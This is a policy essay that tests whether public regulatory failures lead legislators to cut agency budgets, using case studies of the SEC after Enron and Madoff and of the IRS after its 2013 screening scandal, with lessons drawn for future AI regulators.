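# Budget cuts after regulatory failures, and how AI regulators could avoid them

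## The claimed loop and how to test it

A regulator is a public body that makes firms follow rules, for example by inspecting mines, approving aircraft or policing the sale of shares. Many regulators depend on a legislature for their money, and legislators tend to notice them when something has gone wrong. If legislators punish an agency for a scandal or disaster by withholding money, it will have fewer inspectors and poorer data, and will be more likely to miss the next danger. Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence have reason to care whether this happens, because any AI regulator will probably fail publicly at some point.

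The claimed loop has four links. First, the public learns of a failure. Second, politicians and the press blame the agency. Third, legislators withhold money or staff. Fourth, the agency loses capacity, which causes another failure and restarts the loop. Capacity here means the agency's staff, skills, data and equipment relative to its workload.

Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes the federal civil service, made the claim after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In HuffPost's *Don't Cut Civil Workforce*, he warned that staff cuts would bring more missteps, more finger-pointing and a "continuation of the cycle of failure and mistrust". He supported the warning with staffing figures. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The federal road safety agency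 had 119 people in enforcement for 146 million vehicles in 1980. By 2010 it had 57 for 256 million, so each person covered more than three and a half times as many vehicles.

These figures give some support to the idea that thin staffing leads to missed dangers. They do not show that legislators cut the agencies because of earlier failures, and Stier concedes that some troubled agencies got bigger budgets after their scandals. The claim most needs evidence that blame leads to cuts.

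The other steps are not automatic either. Even "failure" is hard to define. Van der Heijden (2022), in *Regulatory failure*, reviewed the academic literature and found that the term usually mixes an analysis of what went wrong with a rhetorical claim that regulation is the reason. Laws often set vague or conflicting goals, so there is seldom an agreed benchmark. For the loop, though, publicity matters more than any benchmark. An agency can keep its budget through years of bad work that nobody notices, while one that does its job tolerably well can be blamed for a disaster that no inspector could have stopped.

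Public opinion may be biased against public services. In an interview with Lalwani (2019), *When Americans get good government service, they mistakenly give the credit*, the political scientist Amy Lerman described experiments in which people read about a service and later tried to recall who ran it. They tended to remember poor services as public and good ones as private. Lerman also described a spiral similar to the claimed loop, in which people who think badly of public services leave them for private ones and the public services weaken. But citizens cannot switch to a rival aviation regulator, so a bad reputation would have to reduce a regulator's funding mainly through the legislature.

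Legislators have their own reasons to blame the agency. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, draws on political science to argue that Congress gains by passing a law in a crisis and leaving the hard details to regulators. Members take the credit if the policy works, and can blame the agency's execution rather than their own law if it fails. Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, says regulators in most democracies face a cycle of inquiries into their shortcomings, and calls the almost exclusive focus on their performance misplaced.

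That matters for the final link, because funding cannot fix a failure caused by the law itself. Van der Heijden's review includes a 2009 salmonella outbreak in the United States that killed nine people and sickened 700. The rules let producers retest a contaminated batch until one test happened to come back clean, and doubling the number of inspectors would not have closed that loophole.

### How a US agency gets its money

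A US agency needs two kinds of law. An authorization sets up the agency or gives it tasks, which form its mandate, and often names a sum that Congress may spend on them. But an authorization provides no money by itself (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The money comes from an appropriation, which Congress normally passes every year. So Congress can authorize a large sum for a new regulator and then appropriate only a small part of it, or nothing.

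*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the yearly cycle. The president sends Congress a budget request, due in early February, and the agency follows with a detailed justification that also accounts for last year's money. In each chamber, one of twelve subcommittees studies the request, typically questions agency officials at a hearing, and drafts a bill. A recent failure can easily come up at the hearing. Each subcommittee works under a spending ceiling, so a regulator competes for money with everything else in the same bill. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. The committee also writes a report, which is a good place to look for the reasons behind a cut. Agencies tend to follow the report, although it does not bind them.

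Congress can also restrict how an agency spends its budget without cutting it. A spending restriction, or rider, forbids the agency to spend its appropriation on a named purpose. The agency may then be unable to do part of its job, even with the same budget and staff as before.

Congress often does not finish its regular appropriations on time. According to Saturno and Lynch, it has passed all of them before the fiscal year began on October 1 only four times since fiscal year 1977, most recently for fiscal year 1997. It covers the delay with stopgap laws called continuing resolutions, which usually fund agencies at the previous year's rate and bar them from starting new programs, though Congress can make exceptions for particular agencies. An agency without any appropriation must stop most of its work. In early December 2026, the government is running on a continuing resolution that expires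 on December 11. Another is the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

Besides withholding a budget increase, stopgaps lead managers to hold back money because they don't know their final budget. Ndiaye's *Bloated Government?* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that officials at the Department of Agriculture sometimes paused job offers when a stopgap took effect. A regulator with new duties is worse off still, because it has to carry them out with funding set at last year's level.

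Some agencies are funded wholly or partly by fees from the firms they oversee. If the law also lets such an agency set its own budget, it doesn't need an annual vote in Congress to approve its spending. If Congress must still approve the spending each year, legislators control the amount even when the money comes from fees.

When legislators cannot agree, an agency commonly gets the same budget as last year, which is in effect a cut whenever prices or workload rise. For example, a hypothetical agency with a budget of $100 million spends $20 million on rent, data and equipment and the rest on 400 employees, who cost $200,000 each including benefits. It handles 2,000 cases a year. Congress holds its budget flat for four years, while all its costs rise by 3% a year and its caseload grows by 10% a year.

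| | At the start | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $100 million |
| Rent, data and equipment | $20 million | $22.5 million |
| Left for staff | $80 million | $77.5 million |
| Cost per employee | $200,000 | $225,100 |
| Employees | 400 | 344 |
| Cases | 2,000 | 2,928 |
| Cases per employee | 5 | 8.5 |

Although no legislator has voted for a cut, the budget has fallen by 11% in real terms. Staff numbers have fallen by 14%, because increases in rent and data costs are paid first, and staff per case has fallen by 41%. The agency would have needed about $165 million in the fourth year to keep its original capacity.

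Holding pay down lets an agency keep more of its staff. Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, reports that President Trump plans to freeze most federal workers' pay at 2026 levels in January 2027. If pay and benefits in the invented agency stayed flat for all four years, it could keep 387 employees instead of 344, but their pay would fall further behind the industry's every year. The Minerals Management Service already had trouble hiring inspectors because oil and gas companies paid considerably more.

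### Two rival patterns

Two law professors who study financial regulation have described what follows a crisis, and neither describes the loop.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, John Coffee of Columbia University describes a pattern he calls the "regulatory sine curve". He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Banks are always organized, while investors are scattered. A crash temporarily changes this because public anger gives ambitious politicians a reason to take up the investors' cause, and Congress passes a strong law. The public then loses interest, but the banks stay organized. Regulators implement the law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually starts to dismantle it.

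Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the curve from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act required regulators to curb bonuses that reward bankers for excessive risk. They proposed rules in 2011, circulated new ones in 2016 and had adopted none by 2018. That year Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the tightest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low and that rushed laws can overregulate, so some of the retreat was sensible. Europe, which moved more slowly after 2008, saw no comparable retreat. Coffee suggests this is because no single party or election can control the European Union's institutions.

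Coffee's argument is about rules and enforcement. Applied to budgets, it implies that a regulator gets more money and new duties after a failure, then gradually loses the money some years later, when few voters are watching. This pattern could end in another disaster, as the loop does, but the cuts would come in quiet times, and the people making them would not need to mention the old failure.

Roberta Romano of Yale argues that financial laws accumulate, whereas Coffee argues that they erode. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2014) holds that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about the causes, and adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. The flaws are very hard to remove because the American system of checks and balances protects existing law. Each crisis adds more law, and Dodd-Frank alone called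 for 398 rules. Four years later, regulators had finished about half of them and missed 45% of the law's deadlines. Romano proposes giving such laws an expiry date so that Congress has to review them once it knows more.

The "iron law" suggests that the forces protecting a regulator's mandate do not protect its budget, though this is an inference and not Romano's own forecast. The mandate is usually written into permanent law, while Congress must renew the appropriation every year. An agency can therefore gain new duties in every crisis and see its capacity shrink without a budget cut, as in the invented example.

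Romano and Coffee disagree about the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. Romano treats it as a law that took decades to repeal despite wide agreement on its problems. Coffee points out that the Federal Reserve had loosened many of the Act's prohibitions during the 1980s, well before the formal repeal in 1999. Both can be right, since Romano is considering the law as written and Coffee is considering its effect in practice. A regulator can likewise be given more duties while becoming less willing to enforce them.

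### Four questions for each case

To tell the loop from its rivals, one can put the same four questions to the history of any agency:

1. Did its funding fall in real terms after the failure?
2. Did those who cut it cite the failure?
3. Did its capacity fall against its workload?
4. Did an inquiry trace a later failure to missing capacity?

A case shows the whole loop only if the answer to all four questions is yes. An agency whose funding rose after the failure and fell years later fits Coffee's curve better, and one with a growing mandate and flat funding fits the budget side of Romano's account.

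The test should measure funding as the amount the agency could spend, adjusted for inflation. Comparisons with the president's request can mislead. Ndiaye notes that the Food and Drug Administration received almost $1.75 billion less than the $8.3 billion it had requested for the 2023 fiscal year. That shortfall doesn't show whether the agency had more or less than the year before. The record also has to cover several budgets, because Congress may have settled a year's money before the scandal broke.

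Motive is the hardest thing to establish. Nash, Ruhl and Salzman (2017) observe that calls to cut regulators' budgets have gone on continuously for well over three decades, so almost any failure will have a proposed cut before it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Shining Light on Regulatory Capture* argues that opponents of regulation get their allies in government to underfund agencies so that they cannot write or enforce rules. The Regulatory Review's *Old and New Capture* infers that Congress probably meant to slow regulators down, because they cost so little that cutting their budgets barely reduces the deficit. But under a subcommittee's ceiling, even a small cut frees money for something else in the same bill, which weakens this inference. Budgets can also shrink without anyone intending to weaken the regulator. Meier, in *The Future of Public Administration in the US*, counts a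 disrupted budget cycle and eroding administrative capacity among the long-term trends in American government, and these could shrink an agency that had never had a scandal.

If a legislator cites an agency's failure when cutting its budget, that is useful evidence that the failure led to the cut, though the failure may only be a pretext. The evidence is stronger if the legislator had previously supported the agency, or if similar agencies without a scandal kept their funding. Experiments on how politicians respond to poor performance can also help, because they can vary performance while holding other factors constant.

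Capacity needs to be checked separately because it can change independently of the budget. Ndiaye reports that the staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which oversees workplace safety, fell by 25% between 1990 and 2010 while the American workforce grew by 20%, leaving 37.5% fewer staff per worker. A budget increase adds no capacity until the agency has hired and trained people.

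The inquiry should come from outside the agency, which has an obvious interest in blaming its budget. The Regulatory Review piece proposes giving this work to inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, and some have already done it. In 2008, by Stier's account, the inspector general responsible for the Federal Aviation Administration investigated how Southwest Airlines had come to fly uninspected jets. The inspector general attributed this partly to the agency's failure to keep up with its scheduled inspections. That finding does not settle whether the agency had too few inspectors or used them badly.

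## The Securities and Exchange Commission after Enron and Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the US markets in shares and other securities. Its staff review public companies' accounts, examine brokers and investment advisers, and bring fraud cases. Congress sets its budget every year. The SEC failed publicly twice within a decade, and after the second failure some members of Congress said they would hold back money because of it. The SEC is therefore where the loop is most likely to appear, if it exists.

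### More money than the agency could spend

The energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in 2002. Both had published false accounts, and the SEC had caught neither in time. Congress responded by giving the agency more money. According to InvestmentNews' *So much for strapped*, the SEC's budget for fiscal year 2003 was $716 million, and it could not spend $103 million of that. It still spent 27% more than in 2002. These figures imply that Congress had offered the SEC nearly 50% more than it had spent in 2002. Spending rose another 22% in 2004.

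Then the growth stopped. Schapiro (2011), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Financial Services and General Government*, described three years of frozen or reduced budgets, from 2005 to 2007, that reduced the SEC's staff by 10%. Investment in new computer systems fell by about half between 2005 and 2009. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, was asking for a bigger budget, so she had reason to stress the damage. But her account is consistent with figures from InvestmentNews, which reports that spending fell by 1.1% in 2006 and 0.2% in 2007. With prices rising by about 3% a year, this was a real cut of roughly 7% in two years. As in the invented agency above, an almost flat budget was enough to shrink the workforce.

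Neither Schapiro nor InvestmentNews links the freeze to Enron. The timing fits Coffee's sine curve much better than the loop, since the budget grew right after the scandal and stopped growing once attention had moved on. The unspent $103 million may also have contributed. An agency that leaves a seventh of its budget unused has a weak case for more, though this is a guess about what legislators were thinking.

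### Did the lean years let Madoff escape?

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street broker, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The Washington Times (2009) reported that prosecutors put his clients' losses at $50 billion or more. The SEC had been receiving complaints related to his business since 1992.

Some legislators first blamed Congress. At a House hearing in January 2009, Paul Kanjorski, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether Congress had given the SEC enough money to do its job, according to WBUR's *SEC Watchdog Undertakes Wide-Ranging Madoff Review* (2009). Senator Charles Schumer of New York later said the agency had been "starved for resources". If they were right, the cuts of 2005 to 2007 helped cause the SEC's failure to catch Madoff. That would fit the last step of the loop, in which cuts lead to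 another failure, even though the first cuts had other causes.

The office of the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and knew of two sceptical press articles from 2001. The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

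The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business. In none of them did its staff check his trades with an independent third party, which Kotz's outside experts considered the most important step in testing for a Ponzi scheme:

- In 1992 the SEC suspected an associate of Madoff's and made sure that the associate's customers got their money back. Nobody asked whether Madoff had taken that money from other clients. Examiners did look at records from the central securities depository, but they got them from Madoff.
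- In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. One team found out from Madoff himself. Both concentrated on front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data and never sent it. In the other examination, a financial institution answered that Madoff's account had shown no activity in the period, and the assistant director who received the answer did not follow it up.
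- The last investigation grew out of Markopolos's 2005 complaint. The enforcement staff learned that Madoff had held no options at all on a date they had asked about, and took no further steps. They spent most of their effort on whether he should register as an investment adviser.

One phone call would have exposed Madoff. The team that never sent its letter said that reviewing the data would take too long, which sounds like a shortage of staff, but Kotz told the senators that the reply would have been very short because Madoff was not making the trades he claimed.

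Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, asked Kotz whether more resources would have fixed the problems (Senate Banking Committee, 2010). Kotz conceded that resources were "a factor", because some examinations had lacked a branch chief. But he said the SEC had spent years looking at Madoff, and extra people would not have helped if they also did the wrong things. He added that many of the junior staff had worked hard but had made little progress for much of that time.

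The dates support Kotz. Examiners were already investigating Madoff in 2004, when the SEC's spending grew by 22% after a 27% rise the year before. Their work continued into 2005, the first year of the 2005 to 2007 budget freeze, and the last investigation began in 2006. But the SEC repeatedly focused too narrowly, assigned inexperienced staff and trusted Madoff's answers too much. It had been failing to check his trades since 1992, so the freeze cannot explain that failure.

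Still, a few details point to pressure on staff time. Some examiners wanted to keep examining Madoff's firm, but their supervisor told them that time was up and they had to start the next examination. Kotz thought the agency cared too much about how many examinations it finished in a year. One of his draft recommendations would require a team called away to a more urgent project to come back and finish the job. Senator Christopher Dodd, the committee's chairman, counted 41 recommendations. Only two call for fuller staffing of individual cases, while most of the others concern procedures, training and the handling of complaints.

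The SEC did lack some of the skills it needed, and capacity as defined here includes skills. Kotz said the investigators "just didn't have the skills to match up with" Madoff, according to The Washington Times. Markopolos blamed the SEC for not recruiting examiners who understood derivatives, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*. It is much harder to blame this lack of skills on congressional budget cuts. In 2003, when the SEC had already received three of the complaints, it had $103 million that it could not spend. Some of that could have paid for specialists, if they would have accepted a government salary. The rapid hiring after Enron may even have contributed to the inexperience of the 2004 and 2005 teams, although Kotz did not raise this possibility.

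### The budget fights of 2011 and 2012

Congress gave the SEC more money in 2009 and 2010, and by early 2011 the agency was just getting back to its 2005 staffing level. Meanwhile, the Dodd-Frank Act required it to write, by Schapiro's count, more than 100 new rules, produce more than 20 studies and reports, and set up five new offices. The act also made the SEC responsible for hedge fund advisers and much of the derivatives market.

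The act authorized larger budgets to match, including $1.5 billion for 2012. But Republicans, most of whom had opposed Dodd-Frank, took control of the House in January 2011. When Schapiro testified that March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the SEC was still running on a continuing resolution at about $1.143 billion a year. The final law for 2011 added $41 million.

The fight over the SEC's 2012 budget was sharper. The bill that funds the SEC also funds the Treasury, the federal courts and more than two dozen independent agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government* (2012) describes the bill's progress through both chambers.

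| | SEC | All agencies in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2011 | $1.185 billion | $44.69 billion |
| President's request for 2012 | $1.407 billion | $48.72 billion |
| House committee | $1.185 billion | $43.14 billion |
| Senate committee | $1.407 billion | $44.64 billion |
| Enacted for 2012 | $1.321 billion | $44.41 billion |

The SEC received $86 million less than the president had requested and $179 million less than Dodd-Frank had authorized. But its funding rose 11% from the year before, while total funding in the bill fell slightly. The House committee had proposed no increase for the SEC, but even that was better than the 3.5% cut it proposed for the average agency in the bill.

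Congress also limited the SEC's freedom to plan ahead. Dodd-Frank had created a reserve fund for the agency's long-term expenses. The fund could take in up to $50 million a year from registration fees and hold up to $100 million. The 2012 law took $25 million out of it.

From 2012 the SEC had to set its fees on share sales, then about two cents per $1,000, to bring in exactly what Congress appropriated. A smaller appropriation would have lowered traders' fees without changing the deficit, so saving taxpayers' money can hardly have been the reason for holding the SEC's budget down.

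### Should a failed agency get more money?

Republicans gave a different reason. InvestmentNews' *SEC must fight tooth-and-nail to get additional scratch* (2012) described their position as a refusal to reward the SEC with a bigger budget after it had missed two huge Ponzi schemes, Madoff's and that of the Texas financier Allen Stanford. It reported that, just before the final vote, Scott Garrett of New Jersey, who chaired the House subcommittee on capital markets, told a conference that he "would not give them an additional dime" until the SEC changed its organization and priorities. It also quoted Jo Ann Emerson of Missouri, who chaired the appropriations subcommittee responsible for the SEC, as saying at the same event that "Funding must be linked to reforms".

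Emerson made the case again in March 2012, when the SEC asked for $1.566 billion for 2013. According to *House Appropriations Subcommittee Discusses SEC's FY2013 Budget with Chairman Schapiro*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, she pointed out that the SEC's budget had grown by 200% since 2001. The agency had still missed Madoff's fraud and had not foreseen the financial crisis. She was reluctant to approve more money until it had dealt with its organizational and structural problems.

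This argument has considerable merit. If every failure brings an agency more money, its managers have less reason to fix what went wrong, and the yearly appropriation is one of Congress's strongest tools for making them fix it. Emerson and Garrett could also cite Kotz's findings as support. Shelby had already interpreted them that way in 2009, when he said the SEC did not know how to use the resources it had.

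But the argument was weaker by 2011 than in 2009. Schapiro had replaced the heads of the SEC's four largest units in her first year. The agency had reorganized its enforcement and examination programs, and examiners now had to check routinely with third parties that clients' assets existed, which would have caught Madoff. Kotz himself had told senators in September 2009 that the SEC was "absolutely" moving in the right direction. He also wanted reforms that cost money, such as specialist training, a better system for tracking complaints and direct access to trading databases.

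The new duties are a bigger problem for the Republican case. Of the 780 posts that the SEC requested for 2012, 468 were for work under Dodd-Frank, including 157 for derivatives. Refusing those posts could not correct what had gone wrong with Madoff, and it would leave the SEC with too few people to watch markets that it had only just begun to oversee. In the remarks reported, neither Garrett nor Emerson named a test that the SEC could pass to earn the money. Without one, legislators could justify withholding it for as long as they liked. By March 2012 Schapiro could point to a record 735 enforcement actions in a year, and Emerson was still unconvinced.

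Madoff may have been a pretext rather than the main reason for the House's reluctance to fund the SEC. Dodd-Frank had also put a smaller regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in charge of derivatives, and the CFTC had no Madoff scandal to answer for. The House proposed to cut the president's request for the CFTC by 44%, from $308 million to $172 million, and his request for the SEC by 16%. Requests are a poor yardstick, but if Madoff had been the main reason, one would expect the SEC to have faced the larger percentage cut.

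Calls to shrink the SEC also long predate Madoff. Remapping Debate's *SEC* (2011), a timeline built from press reports, records that a 1977 Senate committee report rated the SEC's commissioners the best of any agency's. Four years later, advisers to the incoming President Reagan recommended cutting the SEC's staff and budget by 30% over three years. The SEC's chairman warned the White House against a smaller cut of 12%, and the agency avoided it.

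Madoff's fraud probably gave the House a better argument for refusing an increase, and the refusal reduced the final sum, but this effect is much weaker than the loop requires. The SEC's 2012 budget was 46% larger than its spending in 2008, the year Madoff confessed, and Schapiro told Emerson's subcommittee that the latest increase had paid for more than 400 new employees.

### Was the SEC ever short of money?

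As her main evidence of a shortage, Schapiro testified in 2011 that the SEC had enough funding for 12 examiners per trillion dollars that investment advisers managed, down from 19 six years earlier.

Advisers managed $38 trillion in 2011, so a ratio of 12 examiners per trillion dollars means the SEC had about 456 examiners. Schapiro also said that the SEC's total staff was just returning to its 2005 level. If the number of examiners followed the same pattern, there were also about 456 in 2005, and that year's ratio of 19 implies that advisers managed about $24 trillion. On this reading, the SEC had as many examiners as before, and the ratio fell by 37% because assets grew by 58%. Restoring the ratio to 19 would have taken about 265 more examiners. Apart from the posts for Dodd-Frank, the 2012 request included 55 more people for the examination program, which would have raised the ratio to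 13.4 at best.

The ratio has two weaknesses. Rising share prices increase the assets that advisers manage without creating any new firms to inspect. Schapiro's starting point, 2005, was also an unusually good year because it came right after the post-Enron hiring. Remapping Debate reports that the SEC cut its adviser inspectors from 64 to 46 in 1991. At about that time, 17,500 advisers managed just over $5 trillion, so there were roughly nine inspectors per trillion dollars and one for every 380 firms, compared with one for every 26 firms in 2011. The SEC may have counted its inspectors differently in the two periods, but it was clearly better staffed to inspect advisers in 2011 than in 1991.

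The SEC was better staffed but still short of examiners. Schapiro said in 2012 that it was examining only 8% of advisers a year, a rate at which the average firm would wait about twelve years for an examination. Madoff had to register as an adviser in 2006, and the SEC's adviser unit had not examined him by the time he confessed. The low examination rate would explain this for an ordinary firm, but not for one about which the SEC had received six complaints.

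Others deny that the SEC was ever short of money. Richard Breeden, a former chairman, told Congress in March 2009 that the disasters of the crisis "did not arise due to lack of resources" at the SEC, the Federal Reserve or other agencies. He thought agencies with too much money become unwieldy. InvestmentNews found that the SEC's spending had risen 191%, from $311 million in 1998 to $905 million in 2008.

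The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, updated the argument with figures to about 2019. Over ten years, the SEC's budget had grown by 82% and its staff by almost a third. Management and administrative support staff had grown by 60%, but enforcement staff by only 20%. The SEC had one manager for every four employees, compared with one for about every seven across the federal government. It also spent 14% of its budget on information technology, five times the government average.

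Some of these comparisons are unfair to the SEC. Heritage starts its count in 2008, soon after the lean years, which makes the growth look larger, just as Schapiro's choice of 2005 exaggerates the decline. It compares the budget with inflation and the size of the economy, but not with the number of firms the SEC oversees or the duties Dodd-Frank added. The government average for technology includes departments that spend most of their money on benefits or weapons. The figures on management are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that much of the new money never reached the people who catch fraud. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that was pressing the SEC to reform, accepted in 2011 that the agency had "insufficient resources".

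The timing of the SEC's funding seems to have hurt it more than the total did. Steady growth of about 11% a year would have taken its spending from $311 million in 1998 to $905 million in 2008. Instead, the agency received one increase too large to spend, then another large increase, and then lost a tenth of its staff over three years. An agency cannot train examiners in complex fraud when its funding and staffing change this abruptly.

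### Staff and budget in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's largest loss of staff in this period did not follow a failure. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs, and the SEC offered its employees early retirement and payments to leave. In the fiscal year that ended that September, 871 people left, about 18% of the workforce, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026). Most took one of these offers or a similar government-wide one, and the SEC told GAO that it had dismissed nobody in response to the president's orders.

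The enforcement division lost 18% of its staff, the examinations division 14% and the division that oversees investment funds and advisers 24%. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said departing staff had taken specialist or unique knowledge with them. By January 2026 the SEC had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014. The number of investment advisers had risen from 11,800 in 2011 to 15,900, although the number of brokers had fallen from more than 5,000 to 3,200.

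Congress had not cut the SEC's appropriation. Atkins (2025), testifying as the agency's new chairman, requested $2.149 billion for 2026, the same amount Congress had enacted for 2024 and 2025. Prentice and Gillison (2025) reported in *US SEC lays out plan to keep budget flat, lower staff levels* that the request would pay for 4,101 full-time positions, down from 4,548. The request also left about $100 million in case the SEC took over the body that oversees company auditors. Flat funding had begun to reduce capacity before the departures. GAO notes that the SEC stopped hiring at the start of fiscal year 2024 because of its funding levels.

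| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about $440 million | budget, implied by Emerson's figure of 200% growth |
| 2003 | $716 million | budget, of which the SEC spent about $613 million |
| 2007 | $882 million | budget |
| 2008 | $905 million | spending |
| 2011 | $1.185 billion | appropriation |
| 2012 | $1.321 billion | appropriation |
| 2024 and 2025 | $2.149 billion a year | appropriation |
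| 2026 | $2.149 billion | request |
| 2027 | $1.9 billion | request |

The SEC itself has asked for less money for 2027. Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) puts the request at $1.9 billion, 11% below its 2026 request. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) gives $2.08 billion, perhaps because that figure includes money besides the new appropriation. It reports that enforcement received $694 million in 2025 and would get $634 million in 2027. The plan would reduce the staff further, though Congress often resists presidents' budgets, as Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* notes. Jessica Magee, a lawyer who defends firms in SEC cases, expects newly registered advisers could wait longer for their first examination.

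## The Internal Revenue Service after the 2013 scandal

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects nearly 95% of the US government's revenue. It also decides which nonprofit groups are exempt from tax, and in May 2013 this small part of its work became a national scandal. Legislators cited the scandal when they cut the agency's budget over the next two years. Its telephone service then got much worse, and some of the same legislators complained about it while proposing another cut. This sequence fits the loop more closely than anything in the SEC's history. But the IRS's budget had been shrinking since 2011, so the scandal can explain only part of the decline.

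### How the IRS screened political groups

A "social welfare" group may campaign in elections and stay exempt from tax if campaigning is not its primary activity. An IRS office in Cincinnati reviews applications for this exemption. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *TIGTA Releases Report on IRS Mishandling of EO Applications of Conservative Groups* (2013), the office began in early 2010 to pick out applicants whose names included "Tea Party", the name of a conservative protest movement. It later added "Patriots", "9/12 Project" and certain policy positions, including criticism of how the country was being run. The office kept these criteria for more than 18 months.

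Specialists then stopped work on the groups' applications for 13 months because they were expecting guidance from Washington. Their manager thought they were still working on them. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications that the inspector general reviewed and rejected none, while 160 were still open, some after more than three years. The IRS had also asked 98 groups for information it did not need, such as lists of donors.

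The inspector general agreed that most of the applications showed signs of significant political campaigning, but objected to the IRS selecting groups by name. IRS officials said nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria. About two-thirds of the selected groups had none of the three names the IRS used to select applications.

The inspector general blamed weak management and staff who did not know what the law allowed. The Treasury's regulations had never specified how to measure a group's primary activity. A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, because the screening began in the year the IRS's budget peaked, and the workload had not yet grown. Applications from social welfare groups rose from 1,735 in fiscal year 2010 to 3,357 in 2012, which may have lengthened the delays but cannot explain the screening criteria.

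### How much the scandal added to the cuts

The IRS's appropriation peaked at $12.1 billion in 2010. The agency froze hiring in 2011 and paid staff to retire early in 2012, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020). In early 2013, still before the scandal, the IRS lost more money to sequestration, which made automatic cuts across the government.

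Republicans had also opposed more money for the IRS before the scandal. In June 2012, the House Appropriations Committee announced a freeze on the agency's budget at $11.8 billion (*Appropriations Committee Releases Fiscal Year 2013 Financial Services Appropriations Bill*, 2012). It also refused the extra money the IRS wanted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which the agency partly administers.

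Two months after the inspector general's report, the committee went much further and proposed cutting the IRS's budget by 24%. Ander Crenshaw, a Florida Republican who had taken over the subcommittee that funds both the IRS and the SEC, called the inspector general's findings "outrageous and unacceptable" (Crenshaw (2013), in *Opening Statement As Prepared*). Hal Rogers of Kentucky, who chaired the full committee, wanted the cuts and restrictions to last until the agencies had "fixed their broken bureaucracies" (Rogers (2013), in *Opening Statement*).

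Crenshaw also said that the cut was only slightly larger than the 20% reduction that the House's budget limits required for the whole bill. That comparison understates how much worse the IRS fared than the rest of the bill, because the agency accounts for about half of the bill and its own cut is included in the 20%. The committee's figures allow the IRS to be separated from the rest.

| Budget year | Date of House committee bill | IRS | Rest of the bill |
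|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | June 2012, before the scandal | no change | about −4% |
| 2014 | July 2013 | −24% | about −15% |
| 2015 | June 2014 | −3% | −2% |
| 2016 | June 2015 | −8% | about −4% |

The committee treated the IRS better than the other agencies in the bill the year before the scandal, and worse in each of the next three years. One earlier year is limited evidence of how the committee treated the IRS before the scandal, but the change matches what the legislators said. Announcing the bill for 2015, Rogers called the IRS "scandal-plagued and inefficient" (House Appropriations Committee, *Appropriations Committee Releases Fiscal Year 2015 Financial Services Bill*, 2014). Crenshaw compared the agency to a pupil with "a long list of bad grades" who should not get a reward, according to Sunshine State News' *Ander Crenshaw's IRS Cuts Pass the House*.

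The final budgets were less severe because Democrats controlled the Senate. Congress gave the IRS $11.3 billion for 2014, which kept most of the sequestration cut (House Appropriations Committee's *FY 2014 Omnibus* (2014)). The same bill restored the federal courts' funding to its earlier level. For 2015, Congress cut the IRS budget by another $346 million, to $10.9 billion, and the committee justified new restrictions by citing "several instances of impropriety and abuse" (House Appropriations Committee's *FY 2015 Omnibus*). The same law increased the SEC's budget by $150 million.

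Between 2010 and 2015, the IRS's appropriation fell by $1.2 billion. Congress cut about $300 million of this in ordinary budgets before the scandal. If the scandal caused only the 2015 cut, it accounts for a little under 30% of the total. If it also explains why Congress did not undo sequestration for the IRS, the share rises to over 70%. The lower figure is safer, because a House that opposed the health law might have refused to restore the money anyway. The House could shrink an agency without a scandal of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, lost 21% of its budget over the same five years, according to *Environment, Workers, and Financial Protections Among the Hardest Hit*, by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government.

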